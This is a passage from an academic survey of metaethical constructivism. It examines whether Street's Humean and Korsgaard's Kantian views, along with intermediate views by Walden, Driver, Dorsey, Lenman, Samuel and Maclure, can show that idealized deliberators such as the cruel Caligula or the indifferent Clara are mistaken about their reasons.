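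Guardo imagines a believer called Shannon, who usually accepts what her other beliefs make very likely, but not when the conclusion would leave her severely depressed, as scepticism about all value would. She is peculiar, but she certainly has beliefs. Guardo also supposes that she doesn't judge scientific hypotheses by the usual virtues, which he thinks would be enough on its own to make Street's argument unsound for her. Shannon could therefore be a realist, and nothing in her own standpoint would give her conclusive reason to stop being one.

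A Humean might say that Shannon is impossible, because anyone who has beliefs must follow these rules. This applies Korsgaard's strategy to belief, and Street has rejected that strategy for values. It would be strange if Caligula could value things without caring about humanity but Shannon couldn't believe anything without caring about simplicity. Guardo concludes that Street has to give up either constructivism about epistemic reasons or the thesis that constructivism follows from every standpoint, and he would give up the second.

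He doesn't think this is much of a problem for Street. Actual realists do accept the two premises, so she can still argue from them, and she needn't worry about merely possible people like Shannon. This seems right about persuasion, but it is less convincing as an answer to the charge of triviality, because Humeans themselves rely on merely possible people. If the fact that nobody is like Caligula is no reason to dismiss him, it is no reason to dismiss Shannon either.

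Treating constructivism as true only relative to a standpoint would also give Humeans two answers about Caligula. From his own standpoint, he has reason to torture people. From Shannon's, constructivism is false, and if her realism includes the claim that suffering is bad, he has a reason to stop, regardless of what he values. Street's definition was supposed to rule out the second answer by making Caligula's reasons depend on his own standpoint. But that definition is part of constructivism, so it doesn't hold from Shannon's standpoint either.

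Guardo mentions a better option in a footnote, which is for the Humean to deny that constructivism is itself a judgement about practical reasons. Constructivism would then be a theory of what such judgements are about. It would be true for everybody, and Shannon would just lack a reason to believe it. This also limits Greif's worry that, if epistemic reasons depend on standpoints, perhaps he should believe constructivism and his reader should not. The two could have different reasons for belief even if the truth about what reasons are is the same for both.

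This option removes the threat of triviality, but Street would have to defend it against critics who think that "a person's reasons depend on what she values" is a substantive claim about reasons. If they are right, Humeans hold that at least one substantive claim about reasons is true whatever anyone values, and a realist can ask why "Caligula has a reason to stop" couldn't be another such claim.

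## Whether a deliberator can break the rules that make it a deliberator

A realist can say that Caligula deliberates perfectly and is still wrong, because his values fail to meet a standard outside his deliberation. Constructivists have to find their standards inside deliberation, so they rely on constitutive rules, which a person must follow to count as deliberating or valuing at all. Kantians use such rules to criticize Caligula, and Street uses them to criticize Alex and Beth. But it is hard to see how a deliberator could break such a rule, since anyone who broke it would not count as deliberating or valuing.

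1. A process is a deliberation only if it conforms to R.
2. A deliberation is mistaken by the standard of R only if it fails to conform to R.
3. So a process that fails to conform to R is not a deliberation (from 1).
4. So no deliberation is mistaken by the standard of R (from 2 and 3).

Suppose a norm against deceiving people is constitutive of reasoning. The norm can guide Ruth only if she is able to violate it by deceiving Leo, but if she does deceive him, it seems that she isn't reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the worry that, on this view, both immorality and irrationality are impossible. Korsgaard can't accept that result because, as Silverstein points out, she agrees that a standard has no authority over people who cannot violate it.

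The rule that we must take the means to our ends faces a similar problem. *Against All Reason?* holds that the rule is a norm only if we can reasonably expect people to follow it and people can break it. Of the interpretations the paper examines, including Korsgaard's, some meet one condition and some meet the other, but it finds none that meets both.

### Defective by degrees

Korsgaard's main answer is that conformity to these rules comes in degrees. A badly built house with a hole in the roof is still a house, though a worse one. Similarly, an action that does less to unify the person who performs it is "to that extent less of an action", but it can still be an action.

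Korsgaard (2008) argues in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* that an action has to come from the person as a whole. Suppose Ruth stays in bed on Saturday because she has half persuaded herself that Leo won't notice. Her staying in bed is partly the effect of her craving for sleep and partly her own doing. On Korsgaard's account, we can say both that Ruth acted and that she acted badly.

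Suppose we could score conformity to the rules of deliberation from 0 to 1, and that any process scoring at least 0.6 counts as deliberation. A process that scores 0.5 isn't deliberation, one that scores 0.8 is defective deliberation, and one that scores 1 is faultless. The argument against constitutive rules then fails, because a process can follow the rules well enough to count as deliberation without following them fully.

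The figure of 0.6 is invented, and it is unclear what could determine the real one. This matters more for deliberators than for houses, since nobody needs to know exactly when a ruin stops being a house. If the threshold is high, many people ordinarily aren't deliberating, so we can't say that they deliberated badly. If it is low, a person can deliberate while ignoring most of what the rules require, and Caligula may reply that he already conforms as much as he needs to.

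Korsgaard argues that nobody can will something for just one occasion. Perhaps, then, a deliberator must at least act on some principle that carries over from one case to the next, and everything above that minimum is a matter of degree. Silverstein takes the argument to confirm that, for Korsgaard, nobody can act against the categorical imperative. But in her 1992 lectures she used "categorical imperative" to mean only the requirement to act on a law. If she means the same here, a cruel man who acts on a settled principle is still acting.

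Caligula is therefore well above the minimum, and the Kantian has to explain why he isn't at the top of the scale. He has one aim, and nothing in him opposes it. Ruth is torn between Leo and her bed, so Caligula seems more unified than she is. Plato thought that a tyrant ruled by a single craving was the most divided of men, because the craving forces the rest of his soul to follow it. That may be true of human tyrants, but Caligula has no such conflict. *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* (2018) argues that Korsgaard's account fails to explain how there can be evil actions and evil people. To give Caligula a low score, Korsgaard would have to show that ignoring other people's reasons makes a person less unified, and for that she needs her claim that reasons are public.

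### Weak criticism of terrible acts

Silverstein thinks degrees solve only part of the problem. If Ruth believes Leo's new flat is on the third floor when it is on the first, her belief is fully a belief and completely wrong. On Korsgaard's account, no action can be both fully an action and completely bad, because whatever makes it an action also makes it good to the same extent.

He also objects that the worse an action is, the less the standard for actions applies to it. On the invented scale, a petty cruelty might score 0.95 and a massacre 0.65. The standard clearly applies to the petty cruelty, which hardly violates it, but only just applies to the massacre, which violates it badly. Silverstein says that Korsgaard accepts this consequence and even thinks it is a merit of her view, but he thinks it spoils much of the appeal of constitutivism, which was supposed to let us criticize people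 in a way they couldn't shrug off. He quotes Peter Railton, who says that dismissing those who fall short of agency as not one of us "is xenophobia, not criticism."

The objection assumes that how far a standard applies to something depends on how well the thing already meets it. If a builder trying to build a house puts up three walls and no roof, the result is barely a house, but we can still criticize it fully by the standard for houses because he was trying to build one. Korsgaard sometimes writes as if she also thinks that trying is what makes the standard apply. She says that to perform an activity, a person must at least try to meet its constitutive standards, and she compares bad actions to the verbless strings of words that teachers find in essays, which are failed sentences rather than gibberish.

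If trying is enough, a person can deliberate and get everything wrong. But Silverstein argues that Korsgaard can't adopt this view, because she thinks people make themselves into agents by acting, not by trying to act. Someone who tried and failed would then both be an agent, because she tried, and not be one, because she failed.

On Velleman's account, behaviour is an action if it is regulated by the aim of understanding what one is doing, and the action is correct if it achieves that aim. People can pursue self-understanding and fail, so some actions are incorrect. Velleman once suggested that the aim was autonomy, but he gave this up when someone pointed out that every autonomous action would then be correct. His account still does not cover the error that Kantians find in Caligula, who understands very well what he is doing.

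It also isn't clear what Caligula is trying and failing to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates Korsgaard's reply with a person who tries to be benevolent, but so gracelessly that people resent it, and asks whether such a person has violated a requirement or only fallen short of one. Caligula isn't trying to be benevolent. A Kantian could answer that he is trying to act on good reasons but has misunderstood what that involves. The Kantian Barbara Herman suggests something like this when she says that people who act defectively *misrepresent* the constitutive norms.

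*Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* distinguishes breaking a rule from questioning it. The categorical imperative is partly a *regulative* rule of morality, meaning one that governs conduct people could engage in anyway, and an agent can break it as a regulative rule. But she cannot question it as a constitutive rule. This distinction fits a man who lies to get out of trouble and would readily admit that lying is wrong. It explains Caligula much less well, because he has considered the demand to respect other people and rejects it. If nobody can reject that demand, the Kantian must again deny that someone like Caligula is possible.

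### Why Street's deliberators need to overlook something

Street doesn't loosen the rule about means and ends. She says that someone who claims to have conclusive reason to pursue an end but knowingly rejects the necessary means, as the traveller to Rome does, isn't making a normative judgement about the end.

Commentators disagree about how much fails when someone breaks these rules. According to a post on the blog Philosophy Etc (2009), Street thinks that such a person has failed to be a rational agent at all. In *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, Levy reads her as saying that only the conflicting judgements fail. Levy's reading seems more plausible, because someone who is hopelessly confused about getting to Rome can still value her children and her job.

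On Street's view, people get their reasons wrong when they don't know something or haven't connected two of their thoughts. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a blog that summarizes her 2008 paper, gives the example of a man with a diseased leg, which doctors must amputate before the disease threatens his life. He hasn't been told this yet and is sure he has no reason to lose the leg. But he also judges that he has conclusive reason to go on living. For Street, this means he has implicitly judged that he has reason to do whatever is necessary to survive, so his opinion about the leg is false.

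He hasn't broken the rule, though, because the rule covers only judgements that a person holds together in full awareness. Street can therefore agree that no one breaks the rules of valuing and still say that people are often wrong about their reasons.

Once the doctor has explained the situation, it is much harder for the man to be wrong. He may accept that he has reason to have the operation and still dread it, but dread isn't an error of judgement. Or he may decide he would rather die than lose the leg, and if that is what he most deeply values, he is right about his reasons. He could also insist that he has conclusive reason to live and no reason to have the operation. Street would say he can't really be making both judgements.

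The same is true of any fully aware deliberator, one idealized to know every relevant fact and to have all of her judgements in mind at once. If she judges that she has conclusive reason to pursue an end, she knows the necessary means and sees that she has reason to take them. If she sees no such reason, she never made the judgement about the end. She also cannot judge both that she has a reason to do something and that she has no reason to do it. She therefore cannot break these rules, whether she wants to relieve suffering or to cause as much of it as possible.

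In Street's theory, idealizing a person removes the conditions under which she could be wrong. *Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Reason* observes that Street starts from the judgements of real people and doesn't describe optimal conditions for reasoning. It contrasts her with Aaron James, another constructivist, who thinks that practical reasoning done correctly in optimal conditions always reaches the right judgement. James has more rules than Street, including one that tells people which facts to attend to and one that tells them to disregard irrelevant facts. But these rules are formal too. Caligula breaks the rule about irrelevant facts by disregarding his victims' pain only if their pain is relevant to what he has reason to do, and the rule doesn't determine whether it is.

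Street's rule that a person's deeper judgements take priority might seem to be an exception. An ideal deliberator could perhaps break it, but only because, as the case of Joe the smoker suggested, it isn't constitutive of valuing. Street could try borrowing Korsgaard's answer and say that Joe is valuing, but doing it badly. Like Korsgaard, she would then have to explain how badly a person can value things and still be valuing them.

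### What a Kantian means by "mistaken"

Suppose someone informed, consistent and patient ends up endorsing cruelty. A Kantian will say that his deliberation was defective in some respect. A Humean will say that if he knows his judgements conflict, he doesn't really value what he claims to value, and that if they don't conflict, as Caligula's don't, he has made no error.

A Kantian constructivist who calls Caligula mistaken means that cruelty is a bad thing to value, but her only ground for saying so is her account of what deliberating well involves. She thinks his judgement about cruelty is false because deliberation that met its own standards wouldn't support it. A realist gives the opposite explanation, that Caligula's deliberation went wrong because it ended in a false judgement.

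Silverstein's doubts about the word "defective" apply here. A knife made of cotton is defective, but this alone gives nobody, not even a knife-maker, a reason to use steel. Silverstein says that his wife would make a terrible assassin, and he doesn't fault her for it. Caligula might likewise accept that he is a poor deliberator by Kantian standards without seeing this as a fault.

The Kantian can reply that Silverstein's wife has no interest in assassination, whereas Caligula is trying to work out what to do. A person who wants an answer to a question has some interest in whether she is going about it badly. If Caligula has made a slip in logic, he will want to know, because he can see that it spoils his answer. If the alleged fault is that he gave no weight to other people, he can see that giving them weight would have changed his answer. But he can't see why the new answer would have been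 better unless something in his own deliberation already commits him to other people's reasons. Korsgaard's argument about public reasons was meant to show that something does.

Without that argument, a Kantian could still define "deliberating" so that it includes respect for others. Caligula would then deliberate badly by definition, and Street could agree without changing her mind about what he has reason to do.

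## Views between the Kantian and the Humean

Street's ideal deliberator can be wrong about very little, and Korsgaard can fault Caligula only if reasons are public. Several philosophers have tried to allow for more error than Street does without claiming, as Korsgaard does, that every possible deliberator must accept the same moral values. They look for standards that depend on what human beings are like or how they live, not just on one person's values. Clara's case is a good test of these views, because Street may have to say that Clara has no reason to help the flood victims.

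### Duels and queues

Walden thinks that Kantians and Humeans overlook part of the mind, because many actions depend on more than a person's particular values and the practical reason that all deliberators share. When someone insults Igor, who grew up in a culture of honour, he challenges the man to a duel. Igor values his honour, but he has also absorbed a way of seeing insults and what one can do about them. Walden calls this a schema, a term he takes from Sally Haslanger, and compares it to a grammar. English speakers didn't choose their grammar and can't drop it at will, and it shapes everything they say without determining its content.

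Walden argues that schemata affect the reasons people have as well as their behaviour, because without them Street's theory leaves too much open. If Igor values his standing as a man of honour, he seems to have a reason to issue the challenge. But Street's rule covers only necessary means, and the challenge isn't necessary. Igor might talk his neighbours out of believing in duels, or find a clever way to humiliate the man. Walden adds in a note that Street counts a judgement as correct unless something shows it to be mistaken. So Igor would be right whether he judged that he had a reason to issue the challenge or that he had none.

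Street could fill the gap by supposing that Igor has values about every outlandish alternative. Walden finds this implausible, and Igor doesn't need to weigh the alternatives to see that he should respond. Walden assesses Igor's reasons against the options his schema leaves open. Of these, only the challenge would keep his honour, so he has a reason to issue it. Igor's body limits his options in a similar way. When he wants a sip of tea, he doesn't consider and reject teleporting it.

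The same reasoning applies when Igor wants a cup of tea on the way to an appointment and finds a long queue. He could push in and would probably get away with it. But if he has internalized the norm of queuing, he can't both get the tea and arrive on time, even if he thinks the norm is silly and doesn't mind being shouted at. If he judged that his aims didn't conflict, he would be wrong, and Street's theory could not easily explain why.

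Walden extends this to morality using Kurt Baier's view that a social order is a *moral* order only if it raises critical questions about its own rules and tends to change them in light of the answers. People who grow up in such an order learn to see some things as other people's property and some remarks as promises. Walden says that if petty theft never occurs to them as an option, they have no reason to steal, whatever else they value.

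Walden admits that these effects are fragile. A professional burglar can train himself out of the schema, and anyone can leave the community. His account also gives people reasons to follow bad schemata, since Igor's case doesn't depend on duelling being a good practice. He answers that someone who comes to doubt such a norm has to retrain herself as well as change her mind, and perhaps help change the institutions that keep the norm going.

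Idealization creates a further difficulty. A deliberator with unlimited time and all the facts would think about the speech and the clever humiliation. Once she took them seriously, they would be open to her, and she would lose any reason that depended on their being closed. Walden can avoid this by assessing Igor as he actually is, but then an ideal Igor's conclusions are a poor guide to the actual Igor's reasons.

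On Walden's view, whether Clara has a reason to help the flood victims depends on her upbringing. If her people taught her to see anyone in floodwater as someone to rescue, then rescue is her default, and she has some reason to help even though she judges that outsiders don't matter, unless her reflections have already trained the habit out of her. If she instead learned to consider first which side of the border people are from, Walden's view gives her no more reason to help than Street's does.

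### Social creatures and human nature

Julia Driver and Dale Dorsey both start from Hume but look for a standard that depends less on where a person grew up. Bagnoli quotes Driver as holding that some reasons apply to all social beings and are "extractable from the practical point of view of such beings". Driver's example is that another person's well-being gives one at least some reason to act, and she suggests that creatures like us may be unable to do without this thought.

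Driver also relies on the fact that social creatures need to make sense to one another. Suppose Ruth calls Leo generous only because he lent her his car, and a neighbour calls him mean only because he wouldn't lend him one. They are telling each other how Leo treated them, but little about Leo himself. To discuss his character, they have to correct for their own positions, much as people allow for distance when they judge the size of a tower. In *Adam Smith and Moral Facts* (2017), Driver argues that Hume and Adam Smith were right to think that we evaluate from a spectator's standpoint. This departs from Street, who asks what follows from the standpoint of the person deciding.

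On this view, a person can be wrong because she hasn't corrected for her own position, even if her values are consistent. Clara looks like an obvious case, since the flood victims' well-being gives her some reason to help, and a spectator who belonged to neither people would see that reason.

The objection is that Driver hasn't explained why Clara should care what such a spectator would see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry (revised 2025), Driver's idea of human nature is too indeterminate, and Humeans find it hard to explain how animals capable of sympathy come to be *bound* by its norms. The need to be intelligible constrains Clara only loosely, because she mostly talks to her own people, who understand her well. Hume thought that we judge a person's character by its effects on the "narrow circle" of people around him, and a correction of that kind can remove Clara's personal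 biases while leaving the ones she shares with everybody she knows.

Dorsey rejects Street's claim that each person's values determine her own reasons. He thinks reasons are constructed from an evaluative nature that all human beings share. His model is Hume's essay on taste, in which good critics set the standard for works of art. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Someone later empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. In Dorsey's theory, human nature is like the key. When people whose sentiments are "in a sound state" agree about a value, their agreement is evidence that the value comes from human nature.

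This makes deliberation about values more like Rawls's criminal trial than his fair bets, because someone can deliberate with great care and still reach a result that doesn't match what humans value by nature. It also lets Dorsey criticize Caligula without accusing him of incoherence. Dorsey thinks the immoralist is socially dysfunctional and self-defeating, because such a person undermines our shared understanding of ourselves as socially productive beings.

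Clara nurses sick neighbours and her society works, so she isn't dysfunctional, but Dorsey might find a different fault in her deliberation. Bagnoli quotes him as insisting on an "acquaintance requirement" for sound judgement. If this means acquaintance with the thing judged, as it would for a critic of wine or paintings, Clara may not meet it. She knows that the outsiders are cold and hungry, but perhaps she has never spent time with one of them. An informed, consistent and patient deliberator could therefore still be unable to judge soundly.

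If she did sit with them and remained indifferent, Dorsey's verdict would be harder to predict. Favouring one's own group seems as natural as pity, so Dorsey needs to say which tendencies belong to the nature that determines our reasons. He can't pick out the admirable ones without already having a standard for what is admirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar charge of circularity. It adds that people may converge on a value for irrelevant reasons, and that Dorsey rules out in advance that different moralities could be equally valid.

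Dorsey has also moved some way towards realism, since nobody constructs human nature. *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality* (2025), a student dissertation, argues against Dorsey that an amoralist can ask why he should care what human nature values if he doesn't value it himself. This closely resembles Korsgaard's question to realists.

### Deliberating with other people

Driver and Dorsey still imagine one person working out what to value, whereas James Lenman thinks people do this together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he is an expressivist about what moral judgements are and uses constructivism only to explain how people justify them to each other. They do so through shared deliberation that embodies ideals of freedom and equality.

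The participants include a person's own earlier and later selves. Lenman thinks a person has to integrate her commitments over time to deliberate at all, though she doesn't need an essential self that never changes. This would help with the case in which Clara's concern for everyone's suffering faded while she reflected. Lenman can ask whether the later Clara could justify the change to the earlier one. If not, the later Clara has made a kind of error that has no place in Street's theory.

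Torturing people for fun is also ruled out, because it can't survive deliberation among people who treat each other as free and equal. Lenman regards Caligula's failure as political. Caligula may have reflected faultlessly, but he can't live with other people on terms they helped set. Clara's failure would be a milder one of the same type, because she decided what her people owe the outsiders without any outsider taking part.

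Caligula can refuse to deliberate with anyone, and Clara can deliberate only with her own people. The ideals of freedom and equality count against both choices, but participants bring these moral ideals to the deliberation. Lenman accepts this. He thinks that constructivism secures moral objectivity only by substantive moral means, and that expressivism has to supply the metaethics. So Ruth can say without qualification that Clara ought to help, but she is taking a moral stand, not pointing out a flaw in Clara's reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the idea of desire remains a difficulty. If a desire is just a psychological state, it is unclear how it could justify anything, and if it already contains an evaluation, Lenman has to explain that evaluation.

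Samuel, in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, makes other people a condition of being an agent. He thinks Korsgaard brings them into morality too late, and he explains why with a promise to oneself. Suppose Ruth promises herself to smile at strangers more often, and then scowls at one. She has broken a promise *about* the stranger, but not one to him. Samuel suspects that Korsgaard's duties to other people are all a bit like this, because they rest ultimately on what a person needs to do to constitute herself.

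Samuel takes his alternative from Fichte and Hegel. Korsgaard begins with a person who steps back from her impulses, and Samuel asks how anyone learns to do that. He answers that we learn it from people whom we recognize as judges like ourselves and who recognize us the same way. If you treat as holy an object that looks ordinary to me, I could regard you as a faulty instrument and ignore you. But if I take you to be as good a judge of holiness as I am, I have to wonder whether I have missed something, and so I come to see my first impression as something I can question.

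One could try to derive respect for everyone from this, and Samuel attributes such a derivation to Stephen Darwall. But Samuel doubts that any account of agency contains enough to yield a detailed morality. He compares agency to the capacity for language. A child with this capacity has to learn some particular language, but the capacity doesn't determine which one. Similarly, people always recognize each other *as* something, such as friends, colleagues or fellow citizens, and their duties come with these roles. A man who wanders into a courtroom, reaches the stand and describes what he saw isn't a witness, because nobody there recognizes him as one.

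For Samuel, "person" is the most general of these roles, and people had to create it. The idea of equal standing was first religious and then civic, and it spread as separate communities came to share one social world. Korsgaard thinks anyone with a particular identity is already committed to valuing humanity, whereas Samuel thinks the particular identities came first and the general one is still incomplete.

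If Clara lives in a modern liberal society, she owes the flood victims whatever its members owe to persons, and she is wrong to think that they don't matter. Knowing that they are human isn't enough. Samuel mentions Jesuits in early America who baptized people they enslaved, and so recognized their humanity while treating them unjustly. If Clara's society has no role of "person" that extends across the border, it is hard to see what Samuel could accuse her of.

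The Stanford Encyclopedia raises two objections to Hegelian constructivism. If reasons depend on a particular society and its history, people may lose the ability to criticize that society, which is the problem of relativism. Or they may come to see its practices as beyond question, which the encyclopedia calls reification. Hegelians reply that human beings are essentially social, so objectivity is internal to the ways they actually live together. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers it an open question whether this reply avoids reification.

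### Attachment and loss

Street has looked for more common ground than her earlier papers allowed. In *Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss* (2016), she explores a strategy that she also finds in Korsgaard. Ethics would be objective, even without values independent of us, if every agent faced the same problem and an ethical outlook were the best solution to it.

Street's candidate is the problem of loss, which comes with caring about anything at all. Ruth will lose Leo one day, or he will lose her. Clara will lose the people she grew up with, and Caligula, if he cares about anything beyond the moment, has to face losing his power to hurt people. The problem takes a different form for each of them, but Street suggests, in remarks she calls speculative, that the best solution may be the same. Drawing on the Buddhist tradition, she describes a "standpoint of pure awareness",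 from which a person identifies with being aware rather than with the particular creature who has these attachments. Nothing can be lost from that standpoint, and it belongs no more to Clara than to a woman on a roof across the border. It comes with an ethics of compassion that doesn't use the concepts of right, wrong and obligation.

This does bring Street nearer to the Kantians, because she starts from something true of every agent and hopes to arrive at one ethical outlook. Her argument has the same form as the Kantian reply that everyone needs life and freedom, whatever their ends. But in that reply life and freedom are *necessary* means, while Street claims only that compassion may be the *best* solution. To call it the best she needs a standard, and on her own theory that standard has to come from the values of the agent who has the problem.

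Caligula can object that her solution doesn't solve *his* problem. He was afraid of losing the chance to make people suffer, and she proposes to take away his wish to do it. Clara can make a more sympathetic version of the same objection. If, to stop minding the loss of her people, she has to stop seeing the world as one of them, she may feel that she has already lost them. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point that such an impersonal standpoint is in tension with the first-person one and risks alienating people from their own lives.

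Even if the argument succeeded, it wouldn't give Street a Kantian verdict on Clara. Clara's indifference would be a bad way of dealing with a difficulty of her own, so her mistake would resemble a mistake about means, which Street has always been able to recognize. Street also couldn't say that Clara owes the flood victims anything, because the new ethics has no concept of obligation.

### When a whole community agrees

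Most of these views explain Clara's error by her distance from other people, so it matters what they imply when others agree with her. Suppose all of Clara's people meet to discuss the flood. Each of them is informed, consistent and patient, and nobody bullies anyone. After a very long discussion, they agree unanimously that the suffering of outsiders gives them no reason to help.

On Street's earlier view, their agreement is irrelevant, since each member's reasons still depend on her own values. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, gives communities more authority. He defends a Humean view on which moral values, like money or soccer tournaments, depend on what people believe and do together, but no individual can abolish them. The norm against child abuse still applies to a man who sees nothing wrong with it, and others can rightly blame him for violating it.

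Maclure denies that this amounts to majority rule. Members can challenge a norm by showing that it doesn't fit with the community's other judgements. On assisted dying, for example, he thinks we should consider what we already accept about a patient's right to refuse life-saving treatment and about sedating the terminally ill. A minority could win such an argument against nearly everyone. But Clara's people have already made their judgements fit together, so this method has nothing left to correct. Maclure can still point out that a norm is always open to fresh criticism, so their descendants might change their minds, but this doesn't show that Clara's people are wrong now.

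Walden can use Baier's requirement that a moral order must test its own rules. An ordinary community often fails its own tests without noticing, and an ideal one presumably doesn't, so whether the assembly has failed depends on what the tests are. If a rule must be acceptable to everyone it affects, it has. But that test makes concern for outsiders part of the definition of a moral order, and Clara's people can reply that they have only customs, not a moral order, and are happy with them. Enoch's shmagent makes the same sort of reply about agency. Walden expects moral orders to vary significantly between communities.

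Samuel's view offers a better criticism if Clara's people deal with foreigners. They might hold a foreign merchant to his contracts and let him testify in their courts, but treat him as if he doesn't count when his house floods. Samuel thinks that the idea of a person developed as people worked through such contradictions, and O'Neill's argument about whom we already treat as agents would support the same criticism. A community that had never met an outsider would have no such contradiction.

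Lenman would probably object that the outsiders took no part in the discussion, and Driver that the assembly corrected everybody's personal bias but not the one they all share. Smith saw this problem when he observed that if one nation judges its own conduct towards another, the only impartial spectators are neutral nations, which are far away. So Lenman's and Driver's views both allow a unanimous and well-informed people to be wrong. But Clara's people can ask why they should admit the outsiders to the discussion or listen to neutral nations, and the answer relies on ideals or sympathies that they may not have. Bagnoli makes a similar complaint about Driver and Dorsey, who in her opinion recognize that some ethical judgements are meant to hold universally but can't fully justify this.

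According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful whether Lenman, Driver and Dorsey have substantially advanced beyond Street. This seems too harsh in Dorsey's case, because he has a standard by which the assembly could be wrong, whatever its members would accept. One people's agreement is only evidence about human nature, and it is poor evidence if they have never met the people they are judging. All of humanity could agree and still be wrong if their sentiments were not yet in a sound state.

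But human nature itself can't be wrong on Dorsey's view. Suppose that people from every country spent years among strangers, came to know them well, and all still felt that a stranger's suffering was no concern of theirs. Dorsey would have to conclude that Clara had been right about the flood victims, while Korsgaard would say that they had all stopped reflecting too soon.
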